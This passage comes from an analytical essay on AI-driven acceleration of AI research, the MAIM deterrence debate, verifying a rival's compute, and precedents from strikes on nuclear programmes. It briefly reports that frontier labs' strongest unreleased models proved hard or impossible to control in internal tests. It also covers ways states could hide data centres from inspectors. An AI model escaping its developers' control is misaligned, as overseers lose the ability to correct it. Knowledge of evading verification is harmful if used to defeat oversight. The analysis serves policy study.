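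The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the tests, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

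Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good as before, coding tools alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can do. Others at METR disagree, and lines of code are a poor measure of research.

The most serious objection comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running page of comments that a pseudonymous commentator began that year. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited that to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's progress didn't jump until late 2025, so it may simply have caught up with the same technique. If so, the speed-up happened once, and progress should continue at the new rate without accelerating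 further.

OpenAI has published a different measurement, the "loss" of 13 of its models after pretraining, the first stage of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case a sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

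Here too, the kink in the graph could come from ordinary human research that was delayed and then released all at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model released around the turning point as two years of research arriving at once. Mowshowitz also mentions that the shape might be an artefact of the measurement, since OpenAI admits the test sample was small, but thinks this unlikely.

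Loss also misses a large part of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Much of the difference came from the second, trial-and-error stage of training. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke abruptly from its earlier trend in 2026, while two indices of ability stayed on theirs. METR suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use long answers.

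Together, the figures make a recent speed-up at both companies likely. They don't show whether it will cause further acceleration, which matters far more for a standoff.

### How automated research could shorten the timetable

Construction times limit only some kinds of progress. A better training method works on existing computers, as o3 showed. If AI systems could do the research, a better model would find better methods sooner, and those methods would make its successor faster still. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict progress within months that would take many years at the current rate.

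A one-time speed-up in research and a compounding one can give similar results at first and very different ones later. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory takes 12 months to make a certain amount of progress, and that each such step doubles the speed of its research. The next three steps take six months, three months and six weeks, so all four take 22.5 months. If the laboratory's speed had doubled only once, at the start, the four steps would have taken 24 months. The following four steps would take another 24 months with the one-time doubling, but only about six weeks with repeated doubling. If each step made research only a fifth faster, the first four would take about 37 months.

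Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration METR measured compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Arbel and Tokson expect slower progress. They argue that returns from research usually diminish and that the final limits will probably be hardware and electricity, where China has strengths of its own. The largest training runs also take an estimated three or four months, according to gw, and experiments compete for the same computers. METR, however, saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

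Even an intelligence explosion would therefore probably take weeks or months, compared with days in 1914. For a rival government, though, its own response time is a more important comparison than 1914. If it needs a year to build a large data centre and the decisive part of the explosion takes six weeks, it cannot catch up by building after it sees the danger, and could only negotiate, steal the methods or interfere.

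### What could count as a mobilization

A very large training run is a weak equivalent of a mobilization order, although it too has a starting date, costs a great deal and produces something stronger at the end. Developers start such runs regularly to make their next product, so observers can infer little from the start of one about whether a government is preparing for a confrontation. Size is also a poor guide, since o3 became much more capable than GPT-4o without better pretraining.

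Moving computers from customers to research is closer to mobilisation because the machines, like reservists, already exist and normally do other work. A company that raised the share of its computers used for research from a quarter to three quarters would triple its research capacity at once. If its total capacity doubled every seven months, as the record for a single site has, construction would take about 11 months to provide the same increase. Contracts can also move computers between companies. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement for the entire capacity of a rival's data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which gave it about a third as much computing power as the New Carlisle site without any new construction.

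A company that took computers away from its customers would lose revenue and annoy them, so the move would be a fairly good sign of unusual urgency, if outsiders could see it. But they could easily misread it. A company might also do this before a product launch or because demand had fallen. Unlike the German plan of 1914, the move would not commit anyone to an attack, since the company could return the computers the following week.

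A state takeover of the laboratories would most resemble a mobilization order politically, because a government would order it and could hardly hide it for long. A rival would have good reason to think that commercial limits no longer applied. But the takeover would not immediately add chips or electricity, and it might slow the work while officials and researchers settled who was in charge. Any shift in power would come later, so a strike in response would be preventive. The government could also use its new authority to stop dangerous research or let in foreign inspectors, which private owners might refuse to do.

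None of these moments combines all the features that made mobilization so dangerous in 1914. Mobilization was a visible order that greatly increased military strength within days and, in Germany's case, led straight to an invasion. The closest match may be the handover of AI research to AI systems, which could speed up everything that follows and is where MAIM's defenders would draw their line.

### The dispute over red lines

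David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, objects that fully autonomous AI research would be a useless red line, because it might produce superintelligence within days or weeks and leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the interval at months to years. If it is too short, they say, inspections could support earlier red lines that leave more time to react.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no state has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. Courts likewise apply the imprecise word "reasonable" every day. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, but they think states could start with a rough line and clarify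 it through talks or, if necessary, small acts of sabotage.

The comparison with cyberattacks has an important limit, because a laboratory could pass from assisted to autonomous research without any distinct event, as people check a little less of the work each month. When a power grid fails, everyone knows that something has happened, even if they argue about how serious it was.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to apply even a written threshold. Its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much. The doubling can be observed or expected, and AI must plausibly have caused it. In early November 2026 the company said it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra thought, from the public evidence, that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold,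 based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to private data, also found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold. If a company and its chosen evaluators can read the same data differently, a foreign intelligence service would struggle to judge when a threshold had been crossed.

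Deterrence could survive an error of some months if superintelligence were still years away, but not if it were weeks away. Hendrycks and Khoja's case therefore depends mostly on their reply to Abecassis, which is based on forecasts.

The companies have begun a similar argument about limits on themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Loss is a number, but companies use different data and divide text differently, so Mowshowitz doubts that their scores are easy to compare. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but points out that loss ignores the second stage of training. Companies under a limit on loss could put more effort into that stage,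 or use the wait to find better methods.

### What standing down looks like

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

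If the forecasters' model is right, the six-week delay thus gained about two days. Presumably the gain is so small because the researchers keep working, so the run starts later but with better methods, and because other companies do not stop. Such a pause would hardly reassure a foreign government. Israel released reservists just before it attacked in 1967, which made the crisis look calmer but hardly changed what its air force could do. Anthropic did not intend to deceive anyone, but a rival would need to see the research slow down, and not only the large run, before it could relax.

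The estimate is also relevant to sabotage. An attack that only delayed one training run by six weeks, without disrupting the researchers or their smaller experiments, might gain the attacker just as little. Damage to the data centre would take longer to repair and could also interrupt the research.

### How far behind the followers are

Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, the skill that most worries governments (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Späth has seen the same pattern of catching up within months. Arbel and Tokson give an earlier example, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1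 four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

These figures compare released models. OpenAI's loss record includes an internal model ahead of anything it sells, so the gap between the countries' strongest systems could be larger. The followers also benefit from the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. A leader that kept its best models private would make such copying much harder.

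Wildeford and Delaney take the small gap between the two countries as evidence that neither will gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into an unbeatable one. Both could be right, depending on how fast research moves. At a steady pace, a country three months behind can reach the leader's current level in three months, and has little reason to attack. If research speeds up as in the compounding example above, three months could contain more progress than the whole previous year, and the country behind would not know in advance whether that was about to happen.

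## Evidence on how much of a rival's AI progress can be seen

A country three months behind in AI needs to know whether its rival's research is about to speed up. It can measure the rival's buildings and power supply fairly well from outside, and roughly count its chips. It learns about new methods and unreleased models mostly from spies, leaks and what the companies choose to publish.

### Buildings and power

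Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and most large data centres get rid of it with equipment outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes searching satellite images for three things that warehouses and factories rarely have together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre it had already found in Indiana.

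Next they count the cooling units, measure the fans and calculate how much heat the equipment could remove. From that they estimate how much power the computers inside use and, by guessing the type of chip, how many computers there are. At one Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, which implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

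Epoch AI expects its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. If it estimates 500 megawatts, the true figure is probably between 360 and 700. Its analysts sometimes make bigger mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

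In late 2025 Epoch AI's database covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 percent, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it covers are American, and American builders have to file permits that show the number of generators and sometimes include blueprints. Analysts of Chinese sites have less information. Epoch still estimated the power, cost and chips of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, putting the chips at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit.

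Satellite images can also show that a company has overstated its progress. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a picture taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate like this, and a government that believed such announcements would overestimate its rival's progress.

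Once a data centre is running, pictures show little except cars in the car park. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Thermal images may show that a site is in use, because chips that run and need cooling all day keep the site's temperature within a narrow range.

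### Could a state hide a data centre?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as sites get smaller. It relies heavily on a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. In Clymer's sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and missed every site below that.

The reason is again cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large water-cooled equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

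These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Based on Epoch's figures for Horinger, Colossus 2 has the capacity of more than a million H100s, over ten times that of the largest of these hidden sites. On present evidence, a country could not secretly build a rival to the biggest data centres. But it might secretly build one large enough for a dangerous model if better methods reduced the computing such a model needs.

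Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on one piece of open research. Intelligence agencies have intercepted messages, informants and better satellites, so they may do better.

A state could also build data centers underwater or underground, where satellites cannot see them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a training run on 100,000 H100s under the sea is technically possible. The main obstacle is that big training runs need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely hard underwater. Satellites would also have a good chance of detecting the construction. Mines look more practical because technicians could reach the machines and builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining, though a finished underground site may be easier to find than a finished underwater one.

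### Who owns the chips and what they do

Analysts can also look for hidden computing in sales records and company accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Many of the rest probably belong to smaller companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips remain unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden site.

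Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to know what they are being used for. AI companies rent computers from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China is using AI chips without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

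This is a serious gap, because the step most like mobilization would be a company's decision to switch its computers from serving customers to research. The buildings, cooling and chips would stay where they were, and power use would probably change little, since the machines run around the clock either way. Customers might notice slower service or higher prices. To learn why, a foreign government would need someone inside the company or access to its network.

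### Methods and unreleased models

A rival can improve its algorithms without constructing new buildings. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, needed much less money and infrastructure than the leading American models. According to AI Frontiers, senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said the release surprised them. American intelligence had been following Chinese AI for years but apparently gave no warning.

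A foreign analyst who tracked only data centres would also have missed the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026, since growth in computing power did not explain it.

Anyone can test a released model, and can examine its inner workings if its weights (the numbers that training produces) are free to download. Several of the best Chinese models have downloadable weights, so Americans can study them closely. But outsiders see only what a developer is willing to release, some time after the developer finishes it.

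The gap between companies' public and internal models may now be large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said the strongest models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some doubted that anyone should train new ones.

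These sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is imprecise, but there is also public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Mills also attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models. Outsiders learned of these abilities when a company announced a result or an accident became public, possibly long after the models acquired them.

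OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. If either company does release less, people may be safer from misuse, but Beijing will find it harder to judge how far ahead the Americans are and may assume the worst.

Spies could fill part of the gap. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that found leading data centres vulnerable to attackers who could steal models or watch them run. According to the study, sites under construction probably had the same weaknesses. Washington has good reason to fix them, but better security would also leave a frightened rival with less information.

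### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

The companies could publish a measurement of their internal models. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026).

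Perplexity is another way of writing the loss that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. A model reads a text it has not seen and, before each new piece, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂, ... are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then:

loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave each correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely answers. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

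Measuring a model's perplexity can reveal progress that an outside observer would miss by counting chips. A better training method, for example, would lower perplexity even if it never showed up in a satellite image. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computers more efficiently.

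Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his own company's curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out the trial-and-error stage of training and is easy to game. For instance, a developer could choose training data that resembles the test text to lower the loss without making the model much more capable, or choose data unlike the test text to stay under a limit.

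Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress perplexity misses. Among downloadable models that reason at length, newer models outperformed older ones with the same perplexity. This improvement came at 52 percent of the pace at which the best downloadable models improved (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a rival that watched only perplexity would miss about half of the improvement.

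Foreign governments would also have to take the number on trust, because to check it they would need the raw model, before its second stage of training, and the test text, which in OpenAI's case is the company's own code. A company has a reason to look strong if it wants investors, and would have a reason to look weak if its government feared sabotage. Pachocki admits that publishing the figures already gives OpenAI's competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

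### Arnold's case against MAIM

Under MAIM, states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, so they have to recognise one in time. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that they probably could not do this reliably. He wrote that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, as DeepSeek showed. He favoured also monitoring algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, but these are much harder to observe. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for intelligence services to confirm it and for leaders to react.

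Arnold's other two reasons concern spying. There are many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites, and there are others in Europe. China probably has the easier task, because American companies are more open and less secure, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a state that is alert to foreign spies. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up, so the rival cannot tell monitoring from theft. Each side might also spread false information to make its own progress look slower.

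He fears a spiral in which each country expects its rival to attack if the rival believes superintelligence is close, and so concludes that it must attack first. This part of the argument is weaker, because bombing a rival's data centres would not stop the rival from bombing yours unless those data centres were already running its attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the problems Arnold raises come from the race itself. Countries would misjudge each other's progress whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and without agreed steps they might go straight to a serious attack. MAIM would at least give them ways to warn each other first. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to improve information about rivals' progress, because states will not let inspectors in without a strong reason and the threat of sabotage would give them one.

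They are right that abolishing MAIM would not make AI easier to observe. But a government with plans and permission to sabotage will act on some mistaken reports that it would otherwise only have worried about. MAIM could still be worth having if the warnings it encourages prevent more attacks than these mistakes cause, but neither side has evidence on whether they do. Inspections can help only if states agree to them, and build what they require, before the research speeds up.

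### False alarms and missed warnings

In October 1973 Israel could see the Egyptian and Syrian armies but misjudged what their governments intended. A government watching a rival's AI programme could misjudge the rival's intentions in the same way, and could also be wrong about what the rival has built.

Arnold gives an example of each error. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when in fact it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design because it needed no unusual purchases.

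Both errors can come from relying on the same signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 percent chance of beginning a secret rush to superintelligence this year. An intelligence service watches for sudden growth in the rival's computing. A rush would cause such growth 90 percent of the time, and ordinary business would cause it 30 percent of the time. If the service sees the growth, the probability of a rush is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.285), or about 14 percent, so about six of every seven alarms would be false. If it sees no growth, the probability falls from 5 percent to below 1 percent.

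Now suppose that better methods let a rival rush on the computers it already has, so that only half of all rushes involve sudden growth. An alarm now means only an 8 percent chance of a rush. Half of all rushes raise no alarm, so seeing nothing lowers the probability only from 5 percent to 3.6 percent. The service therefore learns less from both an alarm and its absence. In Debs and Monteiro's model, states attack without proof in this situation.

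A more sensitive alarm would catch more rushes but also produce more false alarms. Only additional kinds of evidence, such as a source in the laboratory or information about how it is using its computers, can reduce both missed rushes and false alarms at once.

Mistakes about AI might also last longer. In 1973, Israel's analysts found out they were wrong within hours of dismissing the last warning. Analysts who underestimate an unreleased model might not find out until its owner uses it. Those who overestimate one might never find out, because a laboratory can hardly prove it has no better model in reserve.

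### Kreps on the period before AGI

Sarah Kreps, in her collection with colleagues, calls the time before AGI arrives the "pre-AGI zone", when governments do not know what their rivals have, what they intend or what would provoke them. She argues that this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself.

Kreps's reasoning follows Robert Jervis, a political scientist who described how one state's efforts to protect itself can frighten others. If a state cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive, it assumes the worst and builds up its own, and the rival responds in the same way. Kreps thinks AI makes the problem worse because there are no missiles to count, and because companies set much of the pace for reasons that may have little to do with their governments' plans.

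She concludes that moving through this period quickly and openly may be safer than moving slowly in secret. She also hopes that both sides could use AGI to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, because rivals who made similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

Kreps's argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments and rival companies can follow each other's test results and the scale of training. Secret models of the kind Mills describes would make this assumption much less true. Kreps also acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. Her estimate that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away looks too long after the progress of 2026.

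Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is dangerous because companies in a hurry neglect safety and security. The models of preventive war also count against speed. A quick transition shortens the time in which a government can misjudge its rival, but makes each month's misjudgement more serious and leaves less time to negotiate. Kreps's case for letting rivals see more is stronger than her case for going faster, and a country can accept the first without the second.

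### What inspectors could learn and what they would expose

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control could provide this openness. They say AI is in a "dead zone" because, to be sure a country was keeping its promises, inspectors would have to look deep into its military and commercial secrets. Military and civilian AI are often the same and run on the same kinds of machines throughout the economy. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that are largely separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors can check those without seeing much else.

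Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies agree on marks, separate hardware or safety rules that distinguish military AI systems from civilian ones. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to rich markets. The scheme could help with AI in weapons, but it seems less useful against the fear behind MAIM, since a model that automates research could be dangerous to a rival before anyone has put it to military use.

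Engineers are working on ways to check a data centre without seeing everything in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries data in or out. The taps would record a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. An auditor could later pick some codes and demand the data behind them. The owner would send the data to a secure facility, which would confirm that they matched the codes and check whether the work broke the rules, without revealing anything else to the auditor. An owner could still do forbidden work inside, but the aim is to make it infeasible to send the results out through the wires unnoticed.

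In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a verification system that rival states could add to existing data centres. The details are far from settled, and Cankaya presents the system as a draft and asks experts to point out what is wrong with it.

Such checks work only at sites the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips from the factory is feasible, because one company makes almost all the most advanced ones and three make the memory they need. Finding chips that owners have already hidden is much harder. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest using suppliers' records, since data centres need many specialised parts. They also suggest checking building designs for secret rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Whistleblowers could help even if a state divided its work among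 many small sites.

Inspection is risky even for a state that is keeping its promises. Inspectors who see training data and code could take home the methods that gave a country its lead. They would also learn how a site gets its power and cooling, which a saboteur would want to know. Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from METR's published report, so it would be very unlikely to show that evidence to a Chinese inspector.

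A partial agreement might therefore be easier to reach. Governments could declare their large data centres and let inspectors count the chips, while keeping models and code private. That would reveal little beyond what satellites and sales records already show, and it would make a large secret build-up harder. But inspectors would need to see at least some of the work itself to learn whether researchers had found a better method, or whether a company had moved its machines from serving customers to automated research. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what either would do if it found a violation.

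## What past strikes on nuclear sites and data centres achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest record of what happens when a state tries to stop a rival from acquiring a new capability. An unfinished reactor, like an unfinished frontier model, is of no use in battle, so destroying it gives the attacker no battlefield advantage. The attacker gains time, though analysts disagree in every case about how much.

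### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, the French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, and wrecked the reactor before it had started operating. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. France never rebuilt the reactor.

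Iraq responded to the strike on Osirak by hiding its nuclear work and spending far more on it. Dan Reiter wrote in a 2005 article that the programme grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000, and from $400 million to $10 billion. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, at sites that foreign intelligence services largely missed. It was probably no more than a few years from a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

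The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer goes further in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), arguing that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the raid, and that Osirak was a poor place to start one because French engineers and international inspectors would probably have noticed. On this account, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The raid's defenders reply that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb anyway, and that with a working reactor he would have had two routes to one by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can reliably estimate the delay, because it depends on what Saddam would have done with the reactor.

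Israel's strike on Syria makes a stronger case for bombing. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert. American officials later described it as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded in 2011 that it very likely was a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared away the ruins, put up another building and did not retaliate. No evidence has emerged that Syria has tried to build a reactor since. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to pretend that little had happened.

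The dispute over Syria is about how close it was to building a bomb. American analysts found no plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and they had low confidence that a weapons programme existed. The civil war that broke out in 2011 might have stopped the work anyway, in which case the raid ended it less than four years sooner. But the Islamic State later captured the area, so the raid may also have prevented it from seizing a reactor.

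### Stuxnet

The sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz is the nearest precedent for the covert steps on MAIM's escalation ladder. Security researchers discovered the computer worm Stuxnet in 2010, and journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, thought the Stuxnet worm was a plausible reason. The journalist David Sanger reported that Obama administration officials estimated the sabotage had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. But in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka used inspectors' figures to argue that Iran's enrichment kept growing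 during the attack, and that finding the worm taught the Iranians to protect their equipment.

Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet but did not go to war over it. American officials suspected Iran of the cyberattacks that disrupted several American banks over the next few years. The episode suggests that a state can sabotage another state's programme without starting a war, but that the victim will fix the weakness once it knows about it.

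### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined in, striking the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Before the war, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards their estimate was nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. On those figures, the attacks lengthened the time needed by between three and nine months.

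Other assessments at the time were very different. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported an early finding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, that the strikes had set Iran back only a few months. Unnamed officials said that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. President Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An Israeli statement quoted by Fortune put the delay at "many years", and an Iranian spokesman also said the damage was bad.

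Part of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. Rebuilding an enrichment industry could take many years, but Iran might not need one to make a first bomb. Before the war it had some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched a little further. The IAEA believes about half of this was in tunnels at Isfahan, but has been unable to check since.

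Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The strikes delayed Iran's programme by some months but left the attackers knowing much less about it.

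The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its leader, Ali Khamenei. This time American forces concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leadership and arms industry, while Israel hit several nuclear sites. About two months into the war, after a truce on 7 April, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Ynet that Iran's uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. American officials considered sending troops to retrieve it.

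The truce did not hold, and American strikes were continuing in July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American intelligence analysts expected the strikes to do little to soften Iran's position. The analysts also thought that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, wanted a nuclear warhead for a long-range missile, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reports only that he was more interested in one than his father had been. Iran moved ground troops to guard a fortified nuclear site against a possible Israeli raid. By September the worry was Pickaxe Mountain, a site Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could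 Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

Bombing may have made Iran want a bomb, but the war also changed who was in charge, and intelligence about one man's wishes is unreliable. In August, after two wars, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still have enough material for ten bombs, the same amount as before the first war.

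### Fuhrmann and Kreps on when states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It compares them statistically with the many pairs of states where neither happened. Attacks were more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when the state building the facilities was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests were very different.

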